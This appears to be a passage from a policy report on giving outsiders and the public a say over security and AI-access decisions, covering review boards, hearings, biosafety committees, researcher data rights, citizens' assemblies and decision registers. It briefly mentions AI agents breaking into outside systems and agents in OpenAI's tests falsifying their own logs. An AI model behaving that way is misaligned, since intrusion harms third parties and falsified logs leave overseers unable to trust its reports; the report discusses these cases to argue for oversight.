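Someone could still investigate whether Chainguard was right to publish early. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in February 2022, carried out reviews of this kind in the United States until 2025. It was loosely modelled on the agency that investigates plane crashes, but couldn't compel anyone to give evidence.

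The US Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews, covering the Log4Shell flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read US officials' email on Microsoft's servers. In the third, published in 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. A non-binding review can therefore have an effect, at least when it is public and the company has large government contracts.

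The board's original 15 members included officials, company executives and at least one person from a non-profit, Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security. Moussouris was also a member. Members from industry understood the evidence, but their employers could gain or lose from the findings. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, which competes with Microsoft for email customers. She recused herself from the Microsoft review.

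The board's government officials had conflicts of interest too. President Biden's order had told the board to begin with the SolarWinds espionage campaign, in which hackers reached several federal agencies through a software update. The board started with the Log4Shell vulnerability instead and never published a SolarWinds review, which would have had to examine the performance of agencies whose officials sat on the board. A member with a conflict can usually stand aside, but this doesn't work when half the board has the same problem. Full-time members with no other employer would largely avoid such conflicts, but they would cost more and their knowledge would gradually go out of date.

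In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a group linked to China that had broken into American telephone companies, and the inquiry ended without a report. Congress could help a new board finish inquiries that embarrass the government by giving its members fixed terms, a separate budget and the power to demand documents.

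### An AI threat fusion centre

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a fusion centre to share information before an incident. Such a centre combines intelligence from several organisations so that analysts can see it all together. Hersman argues that when the government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, officials and Anthropic had no shared set of facts and improvised the rules.

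Intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to misuse AI, but they classify much of what they know. Developers can see what people ask their models to do, but may not recognise an attempt by one of those groups. Hersman is most worried about biology, because companies and agencies already have ways to share warnings about cyberattacks but lack established ones for biological misuse.

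The centre was still a proposal when Hersman wrote in July. Other think tanks have suggested similar channels, including a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks. These proposals are meant to connect government with industry. Companies that received secret warnings would have an advantage over outsiders in arguing about what the rules should be.

Secrecy need not rule out independent review. Members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, have security clearances and have examined classified surveillance programmes and published reports on them. A fusion centre could similarly appoint a cleared researcher or lawyer with no ties to the companies to check whether officials were using the centre to favour particular developers. That person would need protection from dismissal. In January 2025, President Trump removed three of the privacy board's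 members, which left it without a quorum.

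## Ways for the wider public to shape the rules

Review boards draw their members from people with rare knowledge or a security clearance. The patients of a clinic that runs Formreader have neither, but there are other ways to give them some influence over disclosure windows and access criteria. The five arrangements below are ordered roughly from the least public power to the most, though that power depends heavily on what the sponsor has promised to do with the result.

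### Open consultation

In March 2015 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public which cybersecurity problems companies and outsiders might solve by agreement. After reading the comments, it chose vulnerability disclosure. NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process* lists four meetings from 29 September 2015 to 7 November 2016. The agency convened the meetings but left the drafting to whoever took part, and they did most of it in conference calls between meetings. Its notice for the last meeting described an "open, transparent, consensus-driven process" to develop voluntary principles (NTIA, 2016).

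The participants formed three working groups, and NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016) describes what each produced:

- A group on awareness surveyed almost 700 researchers and technology providers. Most researchers who reported flaws to companies valued direct communication but still feared legal trouble.
- A group on safety wrote a template disclosure policy for industries where a software fault can injure people, many of which had never dealt with security researchers.
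- A group on flaws that affect several companies worked with FIRST, the non-profit that owns the severity scale. Its draft guidelines covered shared open-source libraries and cases where details come out before everyone is ready.

The meetings produced practical guidance. Nextgov's *Best Practices Out Soon to Connect Companies, Ethical Hackers* (2016) reported that the draft told companies to state clearly when they would not sue. Safe harbours like Anthropic's now contain such promises, though the idea predates the meetings, and nobody can say how many companies adopted it because of them.

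Spectre and Meltdown soon showed that companies could ignore the guidelines. The draft on multi-company flaws had been public for more than five months when Google told the chipmakers about the flaws in June 2017. The companies still left out CERT/CC and the OpenBSD volunteers, and neither could insist on being included. The people who came to NTIA's meetings wrote the text themselves, which gave them more power over it than an ordinary consultation would, but they could not make companies follow it.

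The participants were also an unusual group, which NTIA said included security researchers, software companies, academics and civil society advocates. A process that lasts more than a year, with meetings across the country, suits people whose employers pay them to attend.

A company can consult the public much faster. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026 and took public comments for six weeks.

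Consultation is weak mainly because the organiser can ignore the answers. When a US agency makes a formal regulation, it has to respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the regulation down if it doesn't. A company has no such duty, but it could promise to publish the main objections with its reply to each. This would take little effort and would show whether the comments had changed anything.

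### Public hearings

A legislature can make companies answer questions in public. On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing of all its members on the risks of AI. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would each send a representative. SpaceXAI had responded to a subpoena, but the speaker's office did not expect anyone from the company to appear. According to the Council, this would be the companies' first public testimony under oath since the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

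Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also testified. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI on the current path. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer did not know and said that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as a 20% chance, a reply Menin called "flippant at best".

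Dwyer also said OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. That is vague, but it is a public statement by a named official that a regulator or plaintiff can later quote back to OpenAI. Hearings can produce such statements because witnesses can't choose the questions.

The public also took part. *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, compiled by the civic technology group BetaNYC, counts 106 speakers in ten hours and eight minutes, an average of less than six minutes each, including council members' questions. The privacy group EPIC (2026) asked for action on harms that AI is already causing New Yorkers, a different priority from Coxon's. BetaNYC put the transcript and a table of every speaker's turns online, so people who could not attend the Monday hearing can check what the companies said.

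It is harder to show that the hearing changed anything. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reported ten days before the hearing that the council was already introducing its bills, so the testimony can't have produced them. One proposal would require third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and another would give whistleblowers a share of company fines. The testimony could still affect which bills pass and in what form.

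Businesses also used the hearing to argue against the bills. Three weeks after it, Tomkowitz (2026) submitted the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to ten of them in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*. The Chamber argued that the definitions would cover routine customer-service software, and that several bills would make companies comply with standards nobody had written yet. The second complaint is fair, whether or not the first is, and a hearing can expose such drafting faults in time to fix them.

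A city council has little power over who may use Mythos, but it can hold a hearing to question the company that decides, and it can set conditions for systems used in the city. A hearing depends on elected members wanting to hold one, and public attention soon fades.

### Unaffiliated members on expert committees

American research institutions have given outsiders a vote on dangerous work for decades. Guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued in 1976 require institutions that do NIH-funded research with modified genetic material to have an institutional biosafety committee review it. According to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight With New IBC Requirements*, each committee must have at least five qualified members, including at least two community representatives with no tie to the institution.

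The outsiders are full members who can read the proposals, question the scientists and vote. But the rule fixes their number rather than their share, so two outsiders are a substantial minority among five members but can easily be outvoted among 16. The institution also appoints them.

Virginia Tech's *Oct. 14, 2025 Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) list a "local non-affiliated member" beside more than a dozen others, including virologists, parasitologists and specialists in containing plants and animals. RFUMS's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025), from a medical university in Illinois, record a meeting scheduled for half an hour, with no requests from the public to attend. The minutes show how technical the other members' backgrounds are and how little time a lay member may have to raise a concern, but not whether either committee works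 well.

Much of the research on committee performance comes from a neighbouring field, the review of animal experiments. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a study based on interviews with 28 members of animal ethics committees at four universities in western Canada. The study found a bias towards institutional or scientific interests and suggested that heavy workloads might affect reviews. A group that promotes alternatives to animal research had also complained that scientists were over-represented, in an earlier American study with weaker methods. These findings may not apply to biosafety committees, which deal with different risks. However, both kinds of committee share the likely causes of bias, because the institution picks the members and most of them have the same profession as the applicant.

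A case at Texas A&M University suggests that access to documents can matter as much as a seat on an oversight body. In 2006 a laboratory worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, and the university did not report it to the federal government as required. The Sunshine Project, a small non-profit with no seat at the university, uncovered the case in 2007 because it knew which records to request and had a right to them under state law. The federal disease control agency then suspended the university's work with the most dangerous germs, and the university later paid $1 million.

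NIH has since made such records easier to get. It has published the names and roles of every committee's members since 1 June 2025, and expects institutions to post the minutes of meetings held from that date, with any allowable redactions (NIH's *Implementation Update*, 2025). In August 2026 it proposed a new biosafety policy to replace the guidelines and took comments until 19 October (NIH's *Request for Comment*, 2026). NIH's *Draft IBC Meeting Minutes Template* (2026) recommends that committees require at least one unaffiliated member to be present for decisions, which would stop them from meeting the rule on outside members with people who don't attend.

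A committee that reviews access to restricted models could copy several of these features, including the published names, the minutes and the quorum, but it should not use the same method of appointment. Outsiders have a reason to agree with the developer if it picks them and decides whether to renew their terms.

### A right to data for independent researchers

A researcher with a legal right to a company's records has no vote on its decisions, but can find out what it decided without waiting for an invitation. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives such a right to people who study very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It works in five steps:

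1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. Most applications end up with Ireland's media regulator, because many of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters there.
2. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who funds the work, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or what the platform does about them.
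3. The regulator has 80 working days, about four months, to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would endanger security or confidential information. The regulator rules on the objection.
5. The researcher gets the data under agreed conditions, for example by analysing it on a secure system.

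The regulator makes the decisions, so a platform can't refuse a researcher just because it dislikes the research question. Article 40 also has a simpler rule for already public data, which covers researchers at non-profits that aren't universities.

The clearest results so far concern public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get this data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers. The fine shows that refusing access can cost a company money, but because it also covered other breaches, it does not show how much the Commission would fine a company for that alone.

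The route to non-public data opened on 29 October 2025. A team that applied that day could expect an answer around the end of February 2026, not counting any delay from a platform's objection, so studies using the data have had little time to appear. Until several are published, nobody can say whether the right to access this data produces findings that change what platforms do.

Article 40 doesn't cover restricted models. A chatbot's search feature can have enough users to be covered, but Mythos, which is available only to selected organisations, is not an online platform. Researchers who want AI companies' records mostly depend on the companies to share them voluntarily.

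In spring 2026 Anthropic (2026) tested voluntary access with three groups: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. The contracts let Anthropic review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise left the researchers free to publish inconvenient findings.

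The pilot produced findings that Anthropic might not have looked for. The Stanford group found that people handed over consequential tasks in over half of the conversations, a higher share than earlier research suggested. But Anthropic chose the partners, and it found the process slow and expensive. The privacy rules also made mistakes hard to catch, because nobody could read the conversations behind a misleading category.

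Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and told the researchers which ones and why. It withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards. This sensible precaution affected these three studies very little, but a researcher studying how well Anthropic handles jailbreaks would have lost the most relevant data.

### Citizens' assemblies

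A citizens' assembly tries to find out what ordinary people would decide if they had the time and information. Organisers invite people at random and choose from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. They pay members' expenses and usually a fee. Over several weekends, members hear from specialists who disagree, talk in small groups with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. Members do not volunteer as campaigners or represent employers, so assemblies avoid one weakness of both consultations and hearings.

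Belgium held a panel on AI during its presidency of the EU Council in 2024. Sixty people chosen by lot met for three weekends between February and April and wrote a report on how Europe should handle the technology. EU negotiators had already settled the main text of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could comment on what governments should do next but came too late to influence their most important AI law.

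AI companies have sponsored larger exercises online. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. The participants' principles overlapped by about half with those Anthropic had written. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. That is a small result for the work of 1,000 people, but many such exercises achieve less. Voting on short statements online also involves much less deliberation than three weekends of discussion.

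Assemblies have had more effect where a public body had agreed in advance to respond. In Ireland, 99 citizens spent five weekends on the country's abortion law in 2016 and 2017. Parliament had promised to consider their report, and in the referendum that followed in 2018, 66% voted for change.

The closest precedent for the public shaping the rules on a dangerous technology is from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and some scientists warned that the research might create new diseases. The city council asked for a pause and had a board of residents, none of them specialists in the field, examine the risks. After about 100 hours of work, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under stricter conditions than the National Institutes of Health required. The council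 put the board's conditions into law the next month.

The city appointed the board's members rather than drawing them by lot, so the board was not a citizens' assembly in the modern sense. Its work is still evidence that lay people can understand a technical risk and won't simply ban whatever frightens them. The residents also had an advantage that an assembly on AI might lack, because both sides argued in public from published science, whereas much of the evidence on restricted models belongs to the companies that sell them.

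The main objection to citizens' assemblies is that their members aren't accountable to anyone. Voters can't remove them, and the organiser can steer the result by choosing the question and the speakers. An assembly can more credibly claim to resemble the public than a self-appointed group can, but the public hasn't authorised it to decide. This is a reason to ask assemblies about values and leave the final decision to someone who has to defend it.

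### A register of who decided what

All five arrangements work better if outsiders know which decisions a company has made and who made them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers keep a register of consequential decisions and publish a summary of each. Developers would have to create each entry before anyone acts on the decision, recording who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be stopped or reversed. They would add the outcome later.

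An independent supervisor would read the whole entry. The public would see that the entry exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and how it turned out. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential so that a junior employee could object safely. A developer that withheld information would have to say why and for how long, and could never hide that the entry exists.

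Anthropic has not given the number of its overdue disclosures. With a public register of extensions, someone would have had to approve each extension before the deadline passed, and the public could have counted the entries and seen who approved them. Formreader's name could have stayed secret throughout.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a register of AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, so there would at least be a particular person to ask after an incident like the Medicare breach. It would also have a purpose written in one line, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. A separate system would record what the agent did, because agents in OpenAI's tests had falsified their own logs.

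The proposal's best feature is that a developer can start a register without waiting for competitors or a new law. The developer would publish facts about its management but would not have to reveal what its models can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues see publication as only the first step, followed by a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop certain actions, and then by legislation.

The evidence that registers would work is mostly analogy. The paper collects 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to flight recorders, and argues that almost all began as one small rule. People remember the mechanisms that lasted, so the list can't show how many small rules didn't last. The paper does include failures, such as the auditors who signed Enron's accounts, and it concedes that the theories it draws on don't prove its measures would work. Three of the four authors disclose that they work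 on tools for this kind of decision review.

Publicly naming the people responsible for decisions can also distort those decisions. An engineer who will be named may choose whatever is easiest to defend, as a surgeon can keep a good record by refusing the sickest patients. The paper proposes reviewing how someone decided instead of how things turned out, which helps but won't reassure everyone. Criminals and foreign governments can also use a list of who holds which power to work out whom to pressure.

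A register only informs people, but city council members could use it to decide whom to call as a witness, and researchers could use it to find out what data to request.

### An invented case: 100 places and 1,000 applicants

Suppose a developer has 100 places on a restricted-access programme and 1,000 applicants. It checks identity and security, and 600 applicants pass: 160 large companies, 200 security firms and 240 small organisations, including Formreader's maintainer. It then ranks them by how many people an attack on each could affect, much as Anthropic did for Glasswing. The large companies and security firms get 94 places and the small organisations get six. A small organisation that passed the checks therefore has a 1 in 40 chance of a place, compared with about 1 in 4 for the other applicants that passed.

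The table shows what each arrangement could contribute. The times are estimates based on the examples above.

| Arrangement | What it could settle | What it would need to see | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | The criteria, such as what counts as proof of defensive work | Draft criteria, security requirements, number of places | Six weeks for comments and about as long to answer them |
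| Public hearing | Nothing directly, but the developer would have to justify its criteria | Totals of applications, places and refusals by size and type | One day, after some weeks of preparation |
| Unaffiliated committee members | Appeals and borderline cases | Individual applications, in confidence | Two or three months to recruit, then weeks for each batch |
| Vetted researchers | Whether the developer applied its criteria evenly | Records of all 1,000 applications, without names | About four months for permission, then the analysis |
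| Citizens' assembly | The share of places for small organisations | Evidence from all sides on what each share would cost | Three to five weekends, after months of preparation |

A consultation would probably reveal the fault in the ranking. Formreader's maintainer doesn't know how many clinics use the library, so they can't estimate how many people an attack would affect. Other maintainers would report the same problem, and the developer could accept different evidence, such as how many programs depend on a library.

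The share of places reserved for small organisations is a value judgement. If an assembly reserved 30 places for them, to be filled by lottery, their chance of getting one would rise from 1 in 40 to 1 in 8. The 360 larger applicants would compete for 70 places, and their chance would fall to a little under 1 in 5. This would move 24 places from organisations that might each protect millions of people to organisations that are less likely to get help elsewhere. The developer should promise beforehand to accept any share within a range, say 10 to 50 places. Otherwise, it could ignore the advice that members gave up their weekends to provide.

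An appeals committee needs members who can read a case file. The developer has refused 900 applicants, and if one in ten appeals, the committee will have 90 cases, which would take 45 hours at half an hour each. A committee that met for seven hours a week would finish in about six and a half weeks, while one that met for half an hour a month would need seven and a half years. The developer also has to keep a few places empty, because applicants who win an appeal cannot join a full programme.

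Researchers could compare refusals to find faults in the application process that no single appeal would reveal. Perhaps many of the 400 applicants who failed the first check were small organisations with good security whose staff couldn't answer a form written for companies with a compliance department. Finding 200 such refusals would suggest a problem with the form, even though each one alone looks like the applicant's mistake.

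Running all these steps in sequence would take more than a year. Anthropic forecasts that rivals would have similar models by then, so the head start could be over before the first place was filled. The developer would do better to fill the 100 places immediately under its own criteria, for six months only, and apply the public's rules to the next round. The first applicants would still get an imperfect process, but defenders could start work without waiting for an assembly to finish.

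### Decisions that suit none of them

Some decisions are too urgent for any of these arrangements. If an approved user starts attacking a hospital, the developer has to cut off the account within minutes. When the secrecy around the PHP flaws failed, the maintainers had only hours to decide whether to bring the release forward.

Other decisions have a factual answer that a vote can't improve. Someone who can run the tests should determine whether a patch closes the hole in Formreader, or whether a jailbreak works on a second model. Lay members can ask who ran the tests and whether anyone repeated them.

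Hearings and assemblies are unsuitable for decisions about a named applicant that rest on secret intelligence. Suppose an agency suspects that one of the 600 qualified firms is a front for a foreign military. Publishing the reason would warn the firm and could expose the source, while an unexplained refusal could ruin an innocent company. A judge or a reviewer with a security clearance could examine the evidence, but an ordinary lay committee would have to approve the refusal without seeing it, so its approval would add no scrutiny.
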